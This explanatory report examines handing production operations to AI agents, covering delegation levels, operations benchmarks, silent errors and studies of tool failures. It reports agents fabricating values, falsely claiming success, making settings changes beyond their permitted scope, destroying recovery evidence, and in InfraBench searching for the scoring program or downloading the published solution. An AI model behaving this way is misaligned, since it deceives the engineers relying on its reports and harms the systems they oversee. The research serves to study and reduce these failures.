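# Delegating production operations to AI agents: supervision, the cost of checking, and trust after silent errors

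## What is handed over when an AI agent runs production systems

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a cloud provider's interface or a database. Companies now give agents work once done by system administrators and operations engineers, who keep an organisation's computer systems running. An agent may look for the cause of a fault, change a configuration, install a new version of a program or delete resources that nobody seems to need. Much of this happens in production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Many organisations also keep a staging environment, a copy of production for testing, where a mistake usually inconveniences only colleagues.

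### What operations engineers do

*Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, a profile in the American occupational database O*NET, ranks maintaining networks, machines and their configurations as the job's most important task, followed by backups and disaster recovery, then diagnosing faults. Diagnosing a fault means working back from a symptom, such as a slow website, to something an engineer can change. Configuring a system means setting the values that govern its behaviour, such as how much memory a program may use. Engineers also deploy software (put a new version into production), migrate data from one database or format to another, and delete machines and files that cost money to keep.

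An agent needs credentials to run production systems, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that establish who is making a request and what they may do. An agent that holds an engineer's credentials can do whatever the engineer can do, including things nobody asked it to do.

Changing a live system is the most dangerous part of the job. Such changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to the *Introduction* to Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, the company's name for operations work done by software engineers. The figure reflects one company's experience and comes without a breakdown, but the terms for the remedies Google recommends have become standard. Engineers first release a change to a small share of machines or users, watch for trouble, and if they see any, perform a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. A gradual release shrinks the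 blast radius, which is everything a wrong action can damage.

The case for automating the work is old too. Google warns that without automation, the operations team has to grow in step with the service. It therefore caps its reliability engineers' operational work at half their time, and aims for at most two incidents per 8-to-12-hour shift so that somebody can investigate each one properly. People are also slow to respond. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives repair times of two to four hours for manual work and one to five minutes for systems that decide alone within fixed limits, though it labels these numbers as illustrations, not measurements.

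### One run, from instruction to report

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a fault in a payment service to explain how incidents unfold. A new release stores objects in memory and never discards them. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to clear it, and payments slow down. The checkout page then retries the slow payments, which adds traffic and slows them further, until an alert goes off.

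Suppose the engineer on call tells an agent, "Checkout is slow. Find out why and fix it." The steps that follow resemble those that Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) describe for a similar incident in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. The agent first retrieves the list of recent changes and looks up who owns the service. It then runs a few queries on logs and measurements to distinguish between possible explanations. The model reads each result as text and uses it to decide whether to run another query, run a test, take an action, ask a human for help, or stop, whereas older automation followed the same steps for every incident.

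The agent learns from the queries that memory use began to climb just after the new release. It now has two plausible remedies: it could restart the program, which would reduce the delay for a while but leave the fault in place, or roll back the release, which would remove the fault. So far the agent has only read data. The rollback is its first write, an action that changes the system. In a well-built setup, the command goes through automatic policy checks and runs on a few machines before the rest.

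The deployment system confirms that it has accepted the command. But as Zhao and colleagues write, "A successful API response does not show that the service recovered" (an API is the interface through which one program gives another instructions). Recovery is complete only when response times and the backlog of waiting requests have returned to an acceptable level, so the agent has to wait and measure again. Finally, the agent writes a few sentences reporting the cause, the action and the outcome, which may be all that a busy engineer reads.

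### Four levels of delegation

A company has to decide how much of such a run the agent may carry out alone. Four levels cover most arrangements.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Reads, diagnoses and recommends | Carries out every change | The engineer reads the diagnosis and rolls back the release |
| Proposes | Prepares a change and waits | Approves or refuses it | The engineer sees the rollback command and approves it |
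| Acts, and a person can stop it | Makes changes under observation | Watches and interrupts if necessary | The engineer can halt the rollback partway |
| Acts and reports afterwards | Completes the work alone | Reads the report | The engineer learns of the incident the next morning |

At the "proposes" level, the agent sends a person a permission prompt, a request to allow one action before it runs.

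These levels come from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It built on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank had devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Near the bottom of that scale, the computer suggests options. At level five it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. Level six fits agents only loosely, because a veto comes before the action, while a person who interrupts an agent may do so when the action is already half done.

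Parasuraman and colleagues added a division by function. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or execute it, and designers can automate each of these functions to a different degree. An agent with free access to logs and no power to change anything is highly automated in the first two functions and not at all in the last. Bilal and colleagues apply the same idea to operations, defining a level of autonomy as the tools an agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the checks it cannot bypass.

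Several newer scales exist, many modelled on the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its levels after the user's role, from operator to observer. At the "approver" level, the agent contacts the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. The paper leaves open how to keep such approvals from becoming meaningless. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation allows an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is capable of. It notes that "failures become actions rather than advice" once agents begin to act under supervision.

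The tasks themselves have proved harder to grade. Stack Overflow's *Like self-driving cars, fully AI-automated sysadmins don't exist*, an opinion piece from 2025, uses the zero-to-five scale for self-driving cars. It puts shutting down systems and repairing faults at level two, log analysis at level three and configuration files at level four, with nothing at level five. Configuration files rank high because writing one resembles translation, which language models do well. That reasoning doesn't cover applying the file to production, and Google lists new configurations among the typical causes of outages. A task's grade therefore depends on which steps are counted as part of it.

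Most published systems give the agent little power to act. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six choose their own queries but change nothing, and two can change the system. Researchers tested one of the two, Nissist, in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and the other, STRATUS, on interactive benchmarks. No controlled study has measured outcomes for either in production. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 systems and counted five that propose or make limited changes. They found no evaluation that covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. Both counts cover only the research literature. Companies describe some of their internal agents only in engineering reports, or not at all, so they may already let agents do much more than anyone has publicly tested.

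### Why operations differ from writing code

When a programmer asks an agent for a new feature, the agent returns edited text files. The edit does not affect customers yet. Automatic tests run on it, a colleague may read it, and the old version stays in the repository. But when an agent changes a firewall rule in production, the new rule applies to the next customer's request. Agents' speed makes such changes harder to supervise. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) observes that agents can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one, and can turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors.

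Some changes also cannot be undone. An engineer can restore an old setting if somebody kept a record of it, but a deleted database can be recovered only if a usable backup exists. Data migrations fall in between, because the team can reinstall the old program but orders placed since the switch may exist only in the new format. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approval from reversibility. The designer chooses whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself and on how practical a rollback is. A permission prompt before a deletion lets a person refuse, but it does not make the deletion reversible if they approve. The level of delegation is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one knows which actions it covers.

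A test suite can exercise a program thoroughly, but no suite covers all of production, which consists of many programs, machines and networks, with real traffic and years of accumulated data. Zhao and colleagues describe how queues, retries and automatic scaling move symptoms away from their causes, and how missing logs and sampled measurements leave the evidence incomplete. A test of the end result would also miss unsafe states that occur while a change is being applied. Bilal and colleagues point out that applying the parts of a configuration in the wrong order can create such a state even when the final configuration is correct.

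The contrast is one of degree, since many teams keep their configurations in a repository and review them like code. Network engineers can use Batfish, a tool that builds a model of the network from a proposed configuration and lets them predict its effects before they apply it. Such tools help anyone who wants to delegate, but they check only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

Spinellis recommends giving agents work that is bounded, observable and reversible, with objective checks. Deleting a named server meets most of these conditions but is not reversible. Repairing a backup seems to meet all of them, so it is a good case for examining what the checks measure.

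### Visible and silent errors

People notice a visible error immediately, through an error message, an outage or the agent's own report. A silent error is a wrong result that raises no alarm when it happens, so people find it later, if at all. The terms refer only to when people learn of an error, so a visible error can still be severe. For example, an agent that wipes a customer database and takes the website down has made a visible error.

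In an invented example, a shop copies its orders database to an archive every night. The backup job has stopped with an error message for the last three nights, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it.

In the first version of the story, the agent changes the job's settings and runs it again, and the job still fails with an error. The agent reports that it could not solve the problem, and the engineer takes over the same morning.

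In the second version, the agent's change makes the job read from a folder that exists but contains no data. The job now finishes without an error. The agent reports success, the engineer closes the ticket, and every night the job writes an empty archive. Three weeks later, somebody opens one and finds it empty.

The usual monitoring would miss this. Google recognises three kinds of monitoring output: alerts, which require a person to act immediately; tickets, which can wait a few days; and logs, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. A job that stops with an error can set off an alert or open a ticket, but one that copies nothing and still reports success only leaves a line in a log. The administrator's routine check might not catch it either, because O*NET describes that check as verifying that scheduled jobs, including backups, have completed, and this one has. Google's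 *Data Integrity*, another chapter of the same handbook, says, "No one really wants to make backups; what people really want are restores." A trial restore would check whether the backup serves that purpose, by loading last night's archive into an empty database and counting the orders.

The second version is also a false success, a silent error in which the agent says the task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. Researchers can measure how often this happens by comparing agents' reports with the state of the systems afterward. Here the job returned a success code and the agent repeated it in its report, so the agent need not have hidden anything.

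Even so, the repair left the shop worse off than the original fault did, and the difference grows every night. The shop still had no working backup, but the engineer, who had known this before the agent started, now believed there was one. Spinellis recalls that at Barings Bank, Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the back office that handled its records, so he could conceal his losses until they brought down the bank in 1995. The agent had no losses to conceal, but like Leeson, it both did the work and wrote the only account of it that anyone read.

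## How often agents complete operations tasks

An agent can wrongly report success, as in the backup example, so researchers measuring how often agents succeed have to check the system themselves. They break a test system on purpose, ask an agent to repair it, and inspect the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems with fixed scoring rules.

### How an operations benchmark works

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in a system that runs on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines. The system hosts sample applications, such as a social network and a hotel booking site, and simulated users send them requests. A script creates each problem by injecting a fault. In one case, it gives the social network's user service the wrong network port, so requests to that service fail. The agent can search logs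 and measurements, trace individual requests from program to program, and run commands that read or change the system.

The agent makes two submissions. The first is a written diagnosis, which a second language model compares with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. The questions cover whether the diagnosis names the right component and correctly describes the fault and the extent of the failure. The grading model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. The second submission is a declaration that the repair is finished, after which a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

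Two older benchmarks also use live test systems. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty et al., 2025) scores four tasks separately: detecting a problem, locating the fault, classifying its cause and repairing it. Clark et al. object that the four belong together, because what an engineer finds early in a real incident shapes every later decision. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) has 102 scenarios covering operations, security compliance and cloud spending.

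OpenRCA, also from 2025, uses recordings instead. It contains 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and request traces from 335 real failures, and the agent has to name the cause of each. Recordings are easy to reuse and identical for every agent, but an agent can't change anything in them, so OpenRCA measures only diagnosis.

### Scores for detection, diagnosis and repair

In the first tests, agents resolved 11.4% of ITBench's operations scenarios (Jha et al.), and the best model on OpenRCA solved about 11% of the failures (*Beyond Microservices*, 2026). On AIOpsLab, GPT-4 with a plain command line detected 69% of faults, located 62% and repaired 27%, according to Microsoft's *Leaderboard*. OpsAgent, a more elaborate system built on the same model, detected all of them, located 60% and repaired 67%. The software around the model evidently matters a good deal for repairs.

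Newer models do much better on the same kinds of problem. Clark and colleagues reused 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and Stratus, an operations agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83% of them. OpenRCA remains harder, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models score well under 50% on it.

Diagnosis from recordings also remains hard on a revised version of ITBench. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), agents get 59 recorded incidents, three times each, and must name the components that caused them. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were true causes, so naming the only true cause along with three wrong components scores 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch in May 2026 with 47%. The top three on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page are now GPT-5.6 Sol at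 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns per incident but isn't among the top three.

Across all of SREGym, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%, and Stratus with the same model had the best repair rate, 78.5%. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs. That fell to 53.7% when the researchers added noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program restarting. Agents tended to assume the first plausible anomaly was the cause, and sometimes discarded evidence of the real cause because it was unrelated to the noise they were investigating.

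Agents had more trouble with unfamiliar faults. On 13 problems with no counterpart in earlier benchmarks, Claude Code's combined rate dropped to 28.2%. When a disk began returning read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in all six runs and never proposed examining the disk. Thirteen problems is a small sample, though, and Claude Code did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without, which is hard to explain except by chance.

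*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is one of two later, stricter benchmarks. It tested ten models in 3,000 runs on 20 repair tasks in full business applications, including an online shop and an accounting system. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, had a pass rate of 64.3%. Averaged over all reasoning settings, the pass rates were 59% for Astra and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, too close to rank the two with any confidence. Across eight models, raising reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while more than doubling the cost of a run.

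Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested agents on overlapping faults rather than one fault at a time. They injected about sixty faults within an hour, with around six active at any moment. They called the agent every two minutes and gave it only a growing list of alerts. The best method, Keep-agent with the model Kimi K2.5, linked 77.5% of faults to the right alerts and located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. No method repaired more than 2.4% while the faults were active. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second overall.

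| Benchmark | Source | Agent and model | Detected | Located or diagnosed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Microsoft | OpsAgent, GPT-4 | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| SREGym, without noise | Clark and colleagues | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | not scored | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| SREGym, without noise | Clark and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | not scored | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| ITBench-AA | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol | not scored | 56.2% | not scored |
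| Incident-Arena | Fu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-6 Astra, all settings | not scored | not scored | 59% |
| SRE-Marathon | Tian and colleagues | Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% |

Several test conditions may have lowered the scores in the last row. Tian and colleagues tested two inexpensive models on a budget of under $8 a run. Each fault disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, and the researchers chose the fault rate to strain the agents, not to match an ordinary hour. A simple agent handled no faults from alert to repair in the full test, but handled 16.7% in runs with only five faults. Those short runs also differed in other ways, so fewer simultaneous faults may explain only part of the difference.

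Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

Much operations work happens at a command line, and Terminal-Bench tests a broader range of command-line work. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Version 4.0 has 66 harder tasks, and version 4.1 keeps those tasks but updates the programs that check the answers, so a score means little without its version number. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM noted that leading models scored considerably higher on Terminal-Bench than on ITBench-AA, which suggests that being able to use a command line is not enough to find the cause of an incident.

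### What a passing score can hide

ITBench counts an incident as repaired when its alert clears, and AIOpsLab does so when every service is running. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting programs in a loop. In the checkout incident, a restart would also have passed a test based only on the alert.

Incident-Arena runs its checks for longer, with simulated users sending requests for three minutes after the agent has stopped. The checking program then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those runs passed. In half of the failed runs, the system had not recovered because a backlog was still draining or the fault had left duplicate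 records that nobody had cleaned up. In nearly all the others, the agent had broken a safety rule, for instance by raising a limit on database connections past its permitted maximum after it had already fixed the problem.

In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent made a settings change that the task did not allow. Most of those changes were to a part of the system other than the one with the fault.

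An agent can do damage while diagnosing a problem. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recover a database whose latest changes were in a separate file called the write-ahead log. If the agent opens the database before copying that file, the database software may remove the log and the evidence needed for recovery. Of the 18 combinations of agent and model they tested, 13 destroyed evidence at least once through careless diagnosis of this sort. In another task, which recreated a real incident at a university computing centre, some agents fixed the original fault but left a neighbouring machine unreachable.

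Gao and colleagues also grouped their checks by what each one tested. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup checks came from only two of the 12 tasks, so the last figure may not apply to other tasks.

It helps to compare an agent's work with doing nothing, as Tian and colleagues did. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods increased the amount of failed or slow traffic by 24% to 50% relative to a run in which nobody intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods reduced it.

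Agents sometimes reach the right diagnosis by luck. On Cloud-OpsBench, another benchmark that Fu and colleagues cite, agents named the right cause 76% of the time but gathered the evidence to support it only 38% of the time. *DataTrace* reports that a large share of correct diagnoses on OpenRCA's successor also lacked support. An engineer can't tell such a diagnosis from a sound one without repeating the investigation.

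In InfraBench's database recovery task, which comes from Terminal-Bench, some agents searched for the scoring program, and one downloaded the published solution. Gao and colleagues disclosed this but kept those agents' scores, so results on that task may overstate their ability.

### Repeated runs of the same task

An average over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally at everything or consistently at the same tasks. InfraBench gives agents three attempts at each task, which makes it possible to tell. Its best configuration, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly, or 77.8%. If the eight failures had been spread at random, any given task would have had only about a 1% chance of failing all three attempts. But the agent never fully completed two of the 12 tasks, which accounted for six of the eight failures. On the other ten tasks, it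 succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts.

The weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash was less consistent. It completed eight tasks at least once but failed seven of its 24 attempts at those tasks.

When an agent fails a task only some of the time, a second attempt often succeeds, provided that the first did no lasting harm and somebody can tell that it failed. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent cannot do, so the company has to identify those tasks and not delegate them. Three attempts at a task are too few to identify them, because an agent that fails one time in ten will still succeed three times in a row 73% of the time.

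### From half the time to nearly always

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 50% horizon may be longer.

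Even 80% is a low standard for production, since one task in five would fail. A rough calculation suggests how short tasks would have to be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time. Suppose that an agent's risk of failing is the same for every minute of human work in a task. If it succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Starting instead from the three-hour figure for 80% success gives about eight minutes. METR did not publish these estimates, and the assumption behind them is crude, because it predicts an 80% horizon of about five hours, while METR measured three. Still, a model that completes two-day tasks half the time may be dependable only for tasks that take a person minutes.

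Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. For 100 steps, the probability is 37%. Runs on Incident-Arena averaged 68 steps, and a task of that length would succeed about 50% of the time under the same assumptions. To complete 50-step tasks 99% of the time, an agent would have to make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

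In practice, however, steps affect one another. An agent that settles on the wrong cause will choose its next commands to fit that cause. On SREGym, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. When errors cluster like this, more runs can succeed than the simple formula predicts. For example, if an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, but all of those errors fall in one run out of every hundred, the other 99 succeed.

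Steps also differ in importance. Between 60% and 72% of the tool calls on SREGym only read the system's state. A badly written query usually wastes a few seconds, but a wrong deletion might make the whole task fail.

Recovery is the largest correction, because an agent can often undo an error it notices. Let *e* be the chance of an error in each step, *r* the share of errors that the agent notices and reverses, and *n* the number of steps. If the steps are otherwise independent, the chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step and 50 steps, an agent that reverses half of its errors succeeds 78% of the time, and one that reverses 90% of them succeeds 95% of the time.

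SREGym offers some evidence that recovery works. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try another. With Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and it still repaired 62% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. It could do this because the symptoms persisted, so it could tell that the first repair had failed. However capable the model is, *r* is close to zero for errors that leave no symptom and for deletions without a backup.

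Continuing to change a system after repairing it also carries risk. On Incident-Arena, agents that stopped making changes after completing the full repair passed 70% of the time, against 53% for those that continued. Some of that difference probably arises because agents have more reason to continue when the system still looks unhealthy. But Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared runs of the same task. Agents that declared the repair complete within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that waited five minutes or more on 11 of 12 tasks, by 20 points on average.

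### Results from live operations

Benchmarks substitute for data that companies could in principle collect themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and others now sell operations agents, and Clark and colleagues mention two commercial releases that used SREGym, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0. Yet no cloud provider or large operator appears to have published both a success rate from its own production systems and the method used to measure it. For the rate to be useful, the company would have to report which incidents the agent received, who decided that a repair had worked and how long they waited before deciding. An agent that receives only routine incidents could have an excellent success rate and still be worse than the engineers who handle the rest.

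Bilal and colleagues judge the evidence comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for those that change configurations or act by themselves. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a company should give an agent a higher level of authority only after tests at that level have shown that systems recover and that side effects are acceptable. By that standard, an agent's good record in diagnosis would not justify letting it make repairs. In R2Act, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues cite, between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

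## Silent errors and false reports of success

An engineer who reads only the agent's report depends on the agent to notice when something has gone wrong, whereas a benchmark inspects the system itself. In 2026 several research groups measured how often agents notice, mostly by deliberately giving them faulty data and comparing their answers with the truth.

### How faulty data becomes a confident report

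A silent error often starts when a tool returns plausible but faulty output. In one test in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message. The agent summed those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750.

The agent calculated correctly from real data. Its only mistake was to assume that the rows were complete, and nothing later in the task gave it a reason to reconsider. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them, without retrying the call or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them.

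The same thing could easily happen in the checkout incident. Suppose the agent asks for a week of memory measurements and the monitoring tool returns only those since noon. Memory use seems to start climbing at noon, so the agent blames whatever changed then and rolls back the wrong release. Every program may have worked as designed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, therefore treats such failures as a property of the whole chain: the agent, the code that connects it to the tool, the interface and the tool itself.

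Agents are much better at catching a fault when the tool reports an error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 tasks in simulated systems, including a file store, a trading platform and a ticketing system, and injected one fault into most runs. Some faults produced an error message, because the call timed out, the tool had disappeared or a parameter had been renamed. Agents treated these as a problem in 91.3% of the runs where they occurred. In other runs, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. Agents treated that as a problem in 58.8% of those runs.

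Even 58.8% is probably too high, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked. If they would have reported problems at that rate regardless of whether the tool worked, they detected about 44% of the wrong values. But Kraishan could judge only by what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem and didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

An agent can react to an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as a fuel gauge reading with the tank's capacity. Wrong values had little effect on the final state of Kraishan's test systems, because the agents mostly repeated them in their reports rather than acting on them. An operations agent, however, reads measurements to decide what to change.

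### The RetryRealistic experiments

Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed called RetryRealistic to see what agents do after a tool fails. The agent gets eight tools for jobs such as reading files, running commands, querying databases and fetching data from a web server. The system is small but real, so when a file is locked, the operating system itself refuses access. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative way to reach it.

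The testbed makes one tool call fail in one of nine ways. Three are temporary, and a retry succeeds half the time. The other six persist, so the agent has to find the answer another way or say that it has none. Four agents each completed 525 runs with a fault, 2,100 in total. Another model compared each final answer with the correct answer and graded it as correct, as a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or as an honest failure, in which the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

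DeepSeek-V4 did best, with correct answers in 67.6% of runs and fabrications in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often, in 62.9% of runs, but fabricated in 19.0%. The larger Llama 3.1 model was correct in 33.0% and fabricated in 18.7%, while the smaller one was correct in 18.9% and fabricated in 25.9%. When DeepSeek failed to find the right answer, it fabricated about one time in six, while Haiku did so about half the time, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

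None of the four models was among the strongest of the time. Kaynar and colleagues used more capable ones for supervision and grading, so the error rates they report apply to cheaper agents.

The kind of fault made a large difference, as these percentages for all four agents together show:

| Fault | What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | A shortened or altered result, no error | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
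| Malformed output | Garbled data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | No reply in time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | A server error | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | A refusal for lack of credentials | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Failed command | An error code | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | A message that the item doesn't exist | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
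| Database locked | A message that the database is busy | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

The fabrication rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because it includes runs where the fault had no effect. The fault occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply caused the fabrication by intercepting the same call in the same tasks and varying only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one and 16.0% after a plain denial. DeepSeek fabricated in a quarter of runs after a partial result and never after a denial. The smaller Llama model fabricated at similar rates in the two conditions, 37% and 33%.

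They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model did, but the shares were only about 6% and 4%. Most of the variation must come from something else, such as the individual task or chance.

Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. Part of this gap comes from how the runs were counted, since partial data never look like a failure and all runs with partial data therefore fall into the low-repeat group. Behaviour after degraded data is better evidence against the idea that agents invent answers out of desperation after many failed attempts. In 91% of those runs, the agent repeated the call at most once.

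Agents had trouble recovering from permission denials because the testbed stopped them from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed those changes, DeepSeek's share of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. On a production machine, changing the permissions would override an access rule that somebody may have set on purpose.

#### A monitor that checks the answer

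Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second, stronger model that watches the run and can send the agent advice after an error appears. When the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether its main figures appear in any tool's output and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. The second model then checks only whether the agent answered the question it was asked. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

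An earlier version had the second model judge only whether the answer was a fabrication. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The final version raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Supervision added about six model calls per run, and the agent took an average of 11 steps per run. Haiku's fabrications fell by 6.9 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

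On partial data, the monitor cut fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs, it never intervened because no error had appeared. Recalculating the total doesn't help when the monitor has the same half of the rows as the agent. To catch the mistake, it would need independent information, such as the number of rows in the original table.

### What one more instruction can change

In RetryRealistic, agents could often reach the answer by another route. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Google's gemini-2.5-flash for values that it could get only from one tool, such as an account balance or a server's processor load, and the tool never returned a usable one. In the main set of 688 questions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest by the paper's definition. All but one of these presented an invented or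 meaningless value as fact, and the other withheld the value but gave a false reason for doing so.

When the tool returned an error status, the model never answered dishonestly. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonest answers was 45.3% for a blacked-out value, 23.3% for a corrupted one and 3.5% for a reply that broke off before the value.

That last figure seems to contradict RetryRealistic, where partial data caused the most fabrication. But Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value, so the model could detect that it was missing, whereas a list of sales looks complete even when half its rows are gone.

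They then added an instruction that the model must begin its answer with a line declaring the retrieval either "OK" or "FAILED", along with a list of what counts as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. Two other instructions required the model to verify the data but gave it no standard way to declare a failure, and with these, 4.5% and 6.5% of answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues infer that a model needs a named alternative to answering. They also read the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

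*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines failures the model could plainly see, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment. Six models wrote 3,600 responses to 100 such situations. When given no special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses.

This is much worse than the zero that Sethi and colleagues found for errors with a clear status, and the requests probably explain the difference. Four fifths of Zhu and colleagues' tasks put pressure on the model. In the first three models they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the false success rate reached 85% on tasks that forced a choice. It was also high on tasks that pushed the model to conceal the failure, and close to zero on neutral and merely urgent ones. An engineer who asks "Which of these two backups is the good one?" after the test of both has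 crashed is probably forcing a choice without meaning to.

Several of the studies tried out instructions of this kind, with very different results:

| Added instruction | Study | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether each result is what you expected | Kraishan | Wrong values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Report missing data, never invent a value | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |
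| Report missing data, never invent a value | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication, partial data | 38% | 40% |
| Declare the retrieval OK or FAILED first | Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest answers | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Disclose limits, claim nothing unobserved | Zhu and colleagues | False success | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| State status, evidence, limitation and next action | Zhu and colleagues | False success | 22.8% | 0.8% |

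The most effective instructions targeted failures that left signs in the model's input, such as an error, an empty field or a blacked-out value. They gave the model a fixed place to report these signs. When the data looked complete, general instructions to check or to be honest had almost no effect.
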